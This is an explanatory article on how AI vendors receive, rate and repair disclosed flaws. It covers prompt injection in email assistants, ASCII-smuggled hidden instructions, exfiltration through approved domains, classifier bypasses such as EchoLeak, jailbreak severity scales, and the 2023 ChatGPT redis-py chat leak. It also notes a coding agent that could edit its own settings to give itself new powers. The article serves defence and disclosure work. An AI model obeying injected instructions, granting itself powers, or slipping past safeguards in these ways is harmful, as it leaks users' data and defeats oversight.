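# How disclosed flaws in AI products were fixed, and whether the fixes held

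## LLM products, their flaws and the places a fix can go

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Chatbots, coding agents and office assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot are products built around LLMs. Since 2022, researchers and ordinary users have reported two broad kinds of flaw in these products. Some flaws let people make the model produce material that the vendor's safeguards should block, and others let people extract private data. Vendors have fixed many of these flaws. Some fixes have held, others were bypassed within weeks by a different attack, and in some cases the vendor decided not to fix the flaw. Whether a fix holds depends largely on which part of the product the vendor changed.

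### The parts of an email assistant

An assistant that reads email has most of the parts that matter. Suppose its owner asks for a summary of the latest messages. The model cannot open the mailbox. It can only produce text, and one kind of text it can produce is a request for a tool, meaning a function such as "search mail" or "send mail". Software around the model carries out the request, gets the messages from the mail service and adds them to the model's next input. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, write what the model has to go on at step *t* as

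C_t = ⟨P_sys, I_u, M_t, Ω⟩

P_sys is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions about the assistant's role and limits. I_u is the user's request. M_t is the retrieved content, here the message bodies, headers and attachments available to the model at that step. Ω is the set of tools. The developer writes the system prompt and chooses the tools, but M_t comes from whoever has sent the user mail, so an attacker needs only the user's address to add to it.

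LLM products also have two parts that the formula doesn't include. The display turns the model's text into a formatted page with links and pictures. To show a picture hosted on another server, the app has to send that server a request. Accounts and storage record who has logged in, which mailbox the assistant may open for that person, and which past conversations belong to each user.

### Jailbreaks, injections and leaks

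A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited behaviour. In prompt injection, the user is the victim. A third party hides instructions in content the model reads (an email, a web page, a file), and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers confuse it with jailbreaking. In his experience, people who make this mistake ignore prompt injection because they do not much mind if a chatbot embarrasses its maker.

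A data leak happens when private data reaches someone who has no right to it. Prompt injection can cause one, and so can an ordinary programming fault, such as a bug that makes a server send one customer's saved chats to another.

Injection works because the software joins the system prompt, the request and the emails into a single sequence of tokens, and the model predicts a continuation of the whole. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares this with a much older flaw. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, and a badly written program pastes it into its own query and runs it. Parameterised queries fix this by passing the query and the user's input to the database engine separately, so the engine can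 never interpret the input as an instruction.

An LLM has no such separation between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to prefer the system prompt, or mark the emails as data, but David C argues that these measures impose a distinction the technology itself lacks. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. David C accepts the likeness but worries that it leads people to assume prompt injection can be completely fixed too. He thinks there is a good chance it never will be. He prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". It is a program with privileges, and an outsider always has some chance of getting it to misuse them, so designers have to limit what it can do when that happens.

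According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an LLM product only if the product has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one condition prevents the theft. The email assistant meets all three almost by definition, since the mailbox is private, strangers write to it, and the assistant can send mail. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown the combination, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025. He reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the product's communication with the outside. Removing that condition does the least harm to the product, since an email assistant that cannot read private mail, or mail from strangers, is of little use. The three conditions cover only theft, though. Even if the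 assistant could not send anything out, a hostile message could still make it delete mail or give a false summary.

### Six places to put a fix

Many flaws in LLM products do not involve the model, and their fixes go into ordinary code. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,888 published vulnerabilities in open-source AI components and kept 116 as relevant to LLM systems. In 41 of these, the attack had to pass through a model. The other 75 were familiar faults such as unsafe file handling. A correct code fix guarantees protection against these familiar faults because the code always applies the same check to the same input.

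Code can also limit the harm from flaws that do pass through a model, but where that code is placed matters a great deal. One of the cases in the study is a CVE (a uniquely numbered entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) for LlamaIndex, a toolkit that lets a model write database queries. An attacker could get the model to write a query that created files on the server. An automated repair agent that Ma and colleagues were testing added a filter for dangerous keywords. The filter also produced false positives, meaning it blocked harmless requests, such as queries that happened to contain the word "attach". The human developers had instead configured the database to block the dangerous operation, however the query was worded.

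The keyword filter resembles a point fix, a repair that stops the reported attack but leaves its cause in place. The database rule is closer to a class-level fix, which removes the condition that a whole family of attacks depends on. The difference appears when someone tries a variant, a changed form of the reported attack that exploits the same weakness. In a second case, a chat program displayed unsafe web code from the model. The agent's patch stopped three variants but missed another, because one kind of message took a different path to the screen. The developers' patch cleaned everything at the final point of display. Ma and colleagues replayed a fixed set of malicious outputs instead of attacking live models, so their tests show whether the surrounding code stops an attack after the model has produced malicious output.

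Willison describes closing outbound channels as the usual repair. An outbound channel is any route by which a product can send data to an outside server, such as an image request, a link or a domain lookup. If code closes a channel, no injected instruction can reopen it, but this protects only the channels the vendor has identified. Anthropic limited its Claude Cowork assistant to a list of approved domains, but in January 2026 the security firm Prompt Armor found that one of them, Anthropic's own, would accept stolen files into an attacker's account, as Willison recounts in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. An email assistant is harder to protect because it has to send mail to do its job. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still make it send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message.

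Permissions restrict what the assistant may do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the strictest rule, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The rule is a guarantee if ordinary code enforces it, but it limits the range of tasks the assistant can do. For example, the assistant could summarise a stranger's message, but it could not read that message and then decide by itself to forward an invoice.

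Vendors often ask users to approve each risky step instead of imposing a hard restriction, but the evidence for this approach is poor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic's research vendor replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects, but a confirmation that most people approve still guarantees very little.

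None of this does much against a jailbreak, where the harmful text is itself the answer and needs no exit and no tool. There the vendor has to rely mainly on filters and the model's training. Training lowers the chance that a model will comply, sometimes by a great deal, but some attacks still succeed. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic hired, tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each. With no further safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average against Anthropic's latest models, and in 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, and both figures could change with attacks tuned on the model under test.

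A safety classifier is a separate automated filter that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it flags as harmful. The one in Claude Code stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that the human testers saw. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then attacked it, Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of synthetic attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Vendors can update a classifier faster than they can retrain a model. Willison objects that 95% is a failing grade in security. If a filter has an independent 95% chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker who sends fourteen emails has a better than even chance of getting one through (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). Real attackers also learn from their failures. Stacking filters helps less than it might seem. In EchoLeak, a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a single attack got past a classifier, a link filter and an image allow-list (Willison,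 2025).

The last resort is to withdraw the feature. The delivery company DPD switched off its AI customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers got it to swear at them. While a feature is off, its flaw can't cause harm, but users lose everything useful the feature did. A vendor can also withdraw features for only some users, as OpenAI does with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes limiting web browsing to stored copies of pages and disabling some other features.

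### Four outcomes and the evidence for them

A reported flaw can end in one of four ways.

| Outcome | Meaning | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held so far | The repair is in place and nobody has published a way past it | A dated change by the vendor, preferably with an outside retest that includes variants |
| Bypassed by a variant | A changed form of the attack gets the same result after the repair | A reproduction dated later than the repair |
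| Partial from the start | On release, the repair covers only some forms of the attack, some users or some products | The vendor's own statement of the limits, or a test made at release |
| Not fixed | The vendor declines, calls the behaviour intended, or leaves the flaw open | A written refusal, a list of known issues, or a reproduction well after the report |

A fix listed as "held so far" may still fail later. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a Trajectory Labs test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models with Anthropic's strengthened classifier running. By 27 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he said worked 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026). The 720 attempts came from a fixed set of scenarios, which is a weaker test than an adaptive attack, where the attacker knows the defence and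 changes the attack to defeat it.

Vendors sometimes say that a fix is only partial. OpenAI says on its *Lockdown Mode* help page that the setting does not guarantee that no data can leave, does not stop injections from reaching the model, and does not change network access in the coding product Codex. Google's coding tool Antigravity is a clearly documented case of "not fixed". In November 2025 Google listed data theft by prompt injection in the tool among its "known issues", which it was working to fix and for which it paid no rewards. A vendor's silence is weaker evidence that a flaw remains, because the vendor can make a server-side fix, a repair on its own systems that users need not install, without announcing it.

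The same flaw can have different outcomes at different companies. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which infers protected information from indirect signs. The researchers followed coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after the vendor has had time to repair it. They told 28 LLM providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed fixes in that time, others declined to, and several never answered. All the paper's measurements predate the fixes, and it reports no retest of them. Wu and colleagues got a weaker response when they reported their email attack to 67 vendors. Twenty-two formally acknowledged the risk, but existing email assistants still lacked the check that had blocked the attack in the researchers' prototype.

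Published cases like these are a biased sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often fixes work in general. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Ten vendors ran private reward programmes whose scope only invited researchers could see. Three of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, while ten of the fourteen that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and a full repair may be infeasible. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), is that model safety issues "are not individual,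 discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

The public record therefore leans towards large vendors with a reporting desk, and towards flaws that earn a reward and have a recognisable fix. It also misses most of the flaws that companies find themselves. In July 2026 Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, had got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer by having it follow links inside pages it had already fetched. Anthropic removed Claude's ability to follow such links. It paid Paul no bounty, saying its own staff had already found the flaw, and the case is public only because he wrote about it.

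## Receiving a report and judging its severity

When a report arrives, the vendor must reproduce the flaw, decide whether its rules cover it, rate its severity and set a repair deadline. Software companies have handled ordinary bugs this way for decades, but jailbreaks and prompt injections do not fit the process well. A flaw can stay open because of a decision made at this stage, before anyone has tried to repair it.

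### Reproducing the finding

An LLM can answer the same request differently each time, so one failed attempt to repeat an attack is weak evidence that the attack doesn't work. If an attack works one time in five, three tries will all fail about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) recommends that reporters state how often the relevant prompts produce the bad output.

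The engineer also has to know which system the reporter used. "Claude" can mean any of several models and versions, with or without extended thinking, used on Anthropic's website, through its API or inside another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws. Most asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. A long form helps the vendor sort reports quickly, but fewer people will finish it.

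Possessing images of child sexual abuse is generally a crime whatever the reason, so a tester who gets a model to produce one cannot safely attach it to a report. Only one of the twelve systems gave reporters guidance on this.

### Deciding what counts as a flaw

A prompt injection that steals someone's email looks like a familiar security flaw. A jailbreak usually involves no such loss, and most reward programmes exclude it. Longpre and colleagues report that Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three in its reward programme. It sends the fourth, content violations, to other channels. OpenAI's bug bounty for ChatGPT still excluded jailbreaks in July 2026, according to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal.

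OpenAI and Anthropic make exceptions for the outputs they consider most dangerous. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the rules as of August 2026. In the table, "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Programme | Are jailbreaks eligible? | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, general bug bounty | No | |
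| OpenAI and Anthropic, CBRN bounties | Yes | Accepted applicants only, who sign a non-disclosure agreement and may publish only with the company's consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model | Yes | Open to anyone, unpaid, no non-disclosure agreement; reporters may publish once they have agreed the timing, and may tell other affected vendors |
| Google, reward programme | No | Users can rate an answer or file a legal complaint inside the product |
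| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), bug bounty | No | The company directs reports to an email address |

Anthropic's two programmes differ greatly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government intervened over a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. The dates fit, but this is a guess about motive. Secrecy is also easier to justify for weapons, because someone could use a published jailbreak to get dangerous instructions before the vendor blocks it. But Anthropic's weapons programme forbids participants to disclose even jailbreaks it has already resolved, and this danger does not obviously require that.

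Google also argues that jailbreaks should stay out of its programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods let a vendor block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if repairs do take a long time, that is no reason to do without a private channel for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the channels inside the product and found nowhere to describe a method of attack rather than a single bad answer. They also received no acknowledgement when they used the rating button.

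A company that accepts reports by email may still not respond to them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. xAI may have fixed the flaw without telling him, but he couldn't tell whether anyone had read the report. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from replying, since a record of a known danger can help a plaintiff prove negligence. They give no example of a company failing to reply for this reason.

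Reports of prompt injection can fail at this step too. On 18 September 2025 the cybersecurity company FireTail told Google that its assistant Gemini read text that people could not see. The technique, called ASCII smuggling, uses Unicode characters that screens do not display. An attacker can put instructions in these characters into an email or a calendar invitation, and the assistant reads them when its user asks for a summary. In an example from Cyber Security News, a customer review praises a phone, and hidden text makes the assistant's summary also recommend a scam shop. Google replied that it would take "no action", and FireTail published its findings. Android Authority covered the decision on 8 October in *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025).

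Google said the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by tricking a person, and that acting on it would not make users safer, as BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports. Google's argument has some merit, because a false summary does little harm until the user believes it, and an attacker can also lie in visible text. But users can't check characters that the screen hides from them, and other vendors had a working defence. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack, apparently because they removed the characters, while Grok and DeepSeek were as exposed as Gemini. The characters have few legitimate uses beyond some flag emoji, so removing them would disrupt little and would stop attackers hiding instructions this way, though it would not stop visible injections.

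The word "only" in Google's answer was also doubtful. A month before FireTail's report, Johann Rehberger had published an attack on Jules, Google's coding agent, which runs on Gemini. Willison explains in *The Summer of Johann* (2025) that a task that looked innocent to the developer who assigned it could contain invisible instructions for the agent. Jules can act on those instructions without a person first believing a false summary.

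### Rating a jailbreak

Once a vendor accepts a report, it has to decide how urgent the repair is. For ordinary software, vendors usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw and on the resulting loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A jailbreak may cause none of these losses. The vendor's servers keep running, no records leak, and any harm comes later, when someone uses the model's answer against a third party.

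A jailbreak's danger also depends on what else an attacker could use, which the CVSS base score doesn't account for. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale that does, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had worked on with partners that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale uses four criteria to score jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks.

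| Criterion | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or other public tools already do the same | The model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth: how many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many unrelated tasks |
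| Ease of weaponization: how much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Little skill, and the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

With G, B, W and D for the four scores in that order, the calculation is

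initial level = 0 if G = 0; otherwise the band that contains G + B + W + D

final level ≥ initial level

The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples: a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while getting a model to reproduce a database attack from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

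Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They need this discretion because adding up scores can understate a narrow danger. A clumsy technique that works only once would score almost nothing for breadth or ease, even if it revealed an unknown, critical vulnerability in widely used software. Anthropic lets assessors raise the level for such an output, for a jailbreak that can't be fixed soon, and for one that becomes worse when combined with other open flaws.

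The discoverability score can be zero while a trusted reporter keeps the technique secret, and it goes to the maximum once the technique is public. The severity level can therefore rise on the day of publication even though the model has not changed. This is reasonable as a measure of danger, but a vendor that rates a secret report low and delays the fix may have to rate the same jailbreak much higher after a leak.

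### Scoring against the tools attackers already have

Capability gain can fall as well as rise, and Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j component that many Java programs use to keep logs. The flaw became public in December 2021, and the US standards institute NIST gave it the maximum CVSS score of 10, as Beraud (2024) recounts. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today the model's behaviour would be essentially the same, but every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0.

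The flaw's own CVSS score would not be expected to fall in the same way, because a server that still runs the old component is as easy to break into as it was in 2021. A vendor deciding which jailbreak to repair first needs the CJS score, which measures how much the model helps someone looking for flaws, rather than the CVSS score, which measures the severity of the flaw itself.

The rule also suits Anthropic. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, US export controls had led the company to suspend Fable 5 over a jailbreak that less capable models could match in Anthropic's own tests. A scale that starts from existing tools would rate that jailbreak low. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak looked minor, though by its own account on very limited knowledge, and describes the company as bidding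 to write rules for the whole industry. This doesn't make the rule wrong, but someone other than the vendor ought to check the baseline, because any vendor can lower a rating by taking a generous view of what other tools can do.

A harder problem arises when one jailbreak works on many companies' models. If each company counts its rivals' equally vulnerable models as existing tools, each can rate its own flaw at zero, and none has a reason to make the repair that would remove the capability everywhere. 0DIN, the browser maker Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, instead gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works widely. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10, with 40% of the weight based on how many vendors and models a technique affects and the rest on the range of subjects and the danger of the output. But the formula has no baseline, so dangerous-looking output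 can raise the score even if an attacker could have found it with a search engine. Neither method is enough alone, and a vendor could sensibly use CJS to rank its own repairs and a measure of spread to decide whom else to warn.

Resilient Cyber criticises the draft for leaving out where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak matters far more in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The article also argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility, and that a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, would be a better owner. OWASP is developing its own scoring system, AIVSS, for AI vulnerabilities in general. The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS, so he too has a stake in the outcome.

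His warning about CVSS carries more weight because it rests on long experience. He cites research that found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since stopped basing its repair mandates for federal agencies on CVSS. The base score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or can reach the affected system. A CJS level could mislead in the same way if vendors rely on it alone.

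The industry has still moved towards a common scale. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework very close to Anthropic's draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. It scores four similar criteria from 0 to 3 and uses the same moving baseline. Capability gain has even more influence than in Anthropic's draft, since it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other criteria. The Forum stresses that a zero does not make a jailbreak harmless, and says that vendors should still deal with it under their normal policies. This caveat is useful because, under a moving baseline, an unrepaired jailbreak can drop to zero just because other tools have improved. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

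Both scales cover only cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers still submit weapons jailbreaks to companies' bounty programmes without seeing how their submissions will be graded. The two support the CJS draft and want the same openness in other fields, with an independent expert to hear appeals. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that, even with these working relationships, companies dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

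### Setting a deadline

Under coordinated disclosure, a software vendor usually gets a few months to fix a flaw before the researcher publishes it. The deadline puts pressure on the vendor, and publication lets users protect themselves if the vendor has done nothing. Rehberger applied this practice to LLM products in August 2025, when he set out to publish one report a day. By 15 August he had published fifteen, on ten products that included ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. Vendors had fixed some of the flaws but left what Willison calls an alarming number unfixed, even though Rehberger had given them 90 or 120 days.

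Willison infers that most of the unfixed flaws were left alone because fixing them would have made the tools much less useful. The vendors may have had other reasons, but the flaws themselves make his explanation plausible. The coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file to give itself new powers, and its maker fixed this flaw, which it could do without losing much. Another agent, Devin, could leak secrets through its browser and command line, both of which a coding agent needs. An extra month makes little difference to fixing such a flaw, because the vendor first has to decide which abilities to give up.

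Rehberger justified publication by saying that users could then take steps to protect themselves. Users can do this against prompt injection, for example by keeping secrets away from an agent that reads strangers' text. The argument does not apply to jailbreaks, because if a published technique gets a model to help design a weapon, the people at risk do not control the model and can do nothing about it. Publication still puts pressure on the vendor, but it also gives the method to everyone else. A tester who finds a serious jailbreak therefore has a weaker case for publishing on a fixed date, and depends more on the vendor to act without a deadline.

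Non-disclosure agreements remove the deadline. A tester who has signed one for a weapons bounty cannot threaten to publish if the repair is slow, and may not be free to warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. The older practice, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it, kept a finding from the public for a few months but let the researcher tell other affected parties privately. Anthropic's cyber programme comes close to that. The company has also promised to put interim protections in place promptly when someone confirms a severe jailbreak, and to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, according to @IT's *公開3日で停止した「Claude Fable 5」が復活 AI脱獄の採点ルールも稼働* (2026). "Promptly" is a weaker commitment than a set number of days because an outsider cannot easily show that the company has missed it.

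### Standard reports and legal protection

In March 2025 Longpre and Appel set out proposals from a paper with 34 authors. They wanted a standard report form that records the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it breaks. Because terms of service often ban things that testers have to do, such as reverse engineering, they wanted vendors to offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers who follow published rules. They also wanted a coordination centre to pass each report to every affected company, since a flaw in one model often exists in others.

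The report form has made the most progress. On 1 July 2026, several of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool. It has six required questions and shows others only where they apply. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that without it, a researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms. They call the tool a demo, and at its release it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that does not commit those companies to act on the reports they receive.

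Part of the coordination centre already exists in another form. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has worked with researchers and vendors to get software flaws repaired. FLARE-AI connects to its reporting system, VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT staff review each AI report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. CERT can also issue CVE numbers, but it depends on vendors to make the repairs. The Frontier Model Forum has a separate agreement under which members share information about flaws, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement.

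Legal protection for testers has advanced least. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a vendor's safe harbour, if it offers one, may not clearly cover jailbreak testing, because the vendor's security programme often excludes jailbreaks. Asking a model for harmful output also breaks the usage policy, so a tester may have to admit to a violation to report what the model did.

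## Repairing ordinary software faults that exposed users' chats

Some leaks of users' chats have come from faults that any web service could have, such as a caching error or a database with no password. If engineers can find the steps that cause the leak, they can repeat them after the repair to check whether data still leaks.

### The ChatGPT leak of 20 March 2023

On Monday 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline, and that Friday it published an explanation that traced the leak to redis-py, an open-source Python library for connecting to Redis, a fast data store. ChatGPT kept copies of user information in Redis so that its servers did not have to query the main database for every request.

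The library keeps a pool of open connections to the cache and assigns one to each incoming request, so the same connection may carry a request for Alice's data and then one for Bob's. The library matches answers to requests only by order. It sends a request, reads the next answer on that connection and returns the connection to the pool.

Suppose the server cancels Alice's request after sending it but before reading the answer. The connection goes back to the pool with Alice's answer still on its way. When Bob's request goes out on the same connection, the library reads Alice's answer and gives it to Bob. Bob's own answer then waits for whoever comes next. If the server cancels request *k*, and r_n is the correct answer to request *n*, then

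answer given to request n = r_{n−1}, for every n > k

until something closes the connection.

In *Off by 1*, the GitHub user drago-balto, who used the library, showed this with a short script. The script stored "foo" under the name foo and "bar" under the name bar, cancelled a request for foo, and then sent three more requests.

| Request | Correct answer | What the library returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
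| Value of foo (cancelled after sending) | foo | Nothing |
| Value of bar | bar | foo |
| Ping, which checks that Redis is responding | PONG | False, because the library read "bar" where it expected "PONG" |
| Value of foo | foo | PONG |

In ChatGPT, most of these mix-ups caused an error because the leftover answer was the wrong type of data for the next request. Private data leaked only when the server cancelled a request at just the wrong moment and the leftover answer happened to be the right type. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a surge in cancellations. The company said some data might also have leaked before that day, though it had not confirmed any case.

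Besides the titles, a user might have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation if both were active at about the same time. OpenAI then found that the fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. The details included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. Another subscriber could have seen them only by opening a misaddressed confirmation email or visiting the subscription page at the wrong time, and OpenAI believed that very few people's details had been revealed to someone else.

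### Three releases to repair the library

OpenAI offered the library's maintainers a patch, they released version 4.5.3, and OpenAI described the bug as patched in a post that Friday. But the first public repair was incomplete. In redis-py's *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open*, drago-balto reported that 4.5.3 protected only pipelines, which are batches of commands sent together. If a program cancelled a single command, the reply could still go to someone else.

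The public catalogues record the gap as a separate flaw, CVE-2023-28859, from the first, CVE-2023-28858. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2023-28859* (2023), dated 26 March, two days after OpenAI's post, attributes the second flaw to an incomplete fix for the first. *CVE-2023-28859 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists 4.4.4 and 4.5.4 as the repaired versions.

A better test helped expose the gap. The script in drago-balto's first report triggered the fault only if Redis was slow to answer, and the maintainers had closed that report with a test that drago-balto later said might be unreliable. For the second report, drago-balto put a relay between the program and Redis that delayed traffic by 0.1 seconds in each direction, so an answer took at least 0.2 seconds. The script cancelled the request after 0.05 seconds, reliably before the answer arrived. On version 4.5.3,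 the program kept using the damaged connection. After drago-balto ran the same script on 4.5.4, a maintainer said the 4.4 and 4.5 series contained the fix. The script did not trigger the fault on the older 4.3 series with Python 3.6, but the people in the discussion refused to treat one passing test as proof that those versions were safe.

Developers had reported the fault before the outage. On 7 February 2023, six weeks earlier, merunes-goldman (2023), in *Aioredis cancellation of blocking operations stucks next operations*, described a related problem in which a cancelled command made the next one hang. An even earlier discussion, redis-py's *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection*, covers the same underlying fault. One contributor wrote that it had come back twice, in versions 3.0 and 4.2. Another recalled encountering it at Lyft's bike and scooter business, where a server would take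 about a day to go wrong and staff would often just shut it down. The engineer eventually found the cause, kept the company on an older version of the library and added a test to stop colleagues from upgrading without noticing the danger.

The fault returned partly because developers disagreed about what should happen to an interrupted connection. Programs that subscribe to messages through Redis may wait a long time for the next one. They may need to stop waiting without closing the connection, since they could miss messages while reconnecting. One developer had changed the library for such programs so that an interruption no longer closed the connection, but the change left old answers behind when ordinary requests were interrupted. He acknowledged that better tests would probably have caught the problem.

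A later code change by redis-py resolved the problem by closing interrupted connections by default. Code that needs to keep a connection open, such as a subscription, must override the default. The change also added a regression test, an automatic check for the old fault, which cancels a command and confirms that the next one still works. redis-py's *pypi redis 4.5.5* lists the change among ordinary bug fixes, so it seems to have made the design sturdier rather than repaired a third known leak. drago-balto had already proposed closing the connection in the first report.

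Version 4.5.3 behaved like a point fix, because it covered one kind of command and left others exposed. The default in 4.5.5 is much closer to a class-level fix, because it applies to any interrupted command that isn't specifically exempted.

NVD's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023) rates the attack as difficult and the loss of confidentiality as low, which gives the fault a CVSS base score of 3.7 out of 10. That score may be reasonable for a typical program that uses the library, but it did not reflect the harm in ChatGPT, where the fault showed people strangers' chats and payment details because so many users shared the same connections.

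### Checking who owns the data

OpenAI also added a check in its own code that data from the cache belongs to the user who asked for it. It has not published the code, but the rule amounts to

release a record to user u only if owner(record) = u

If the cache returns Alice's record when Bob asks for his, the server can discard it and query the main database.

This check works regardless of what caused the mix-up. It should block Alice's record whether the program cancelled a pipeline, cancelled a single command or failed in a way nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI did not say in its post which version of redis-py ChatGPT was running, so ChatGPT may have had the gap that remained in 4.5.3. The check makes the version much less important, and it would also help if a future version brought the fault back for a third time.

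It also protects against a wrong diagnosis. OpenAI wrote that the bug appeared only in the part of the library that handles Redis Cluster, a set of Redis servers that share the load. But drago-balto's scripts produced the same fault with the ordinary client for a single server. A repair based only on OpenAI's description could have left the single-server client unfixed.

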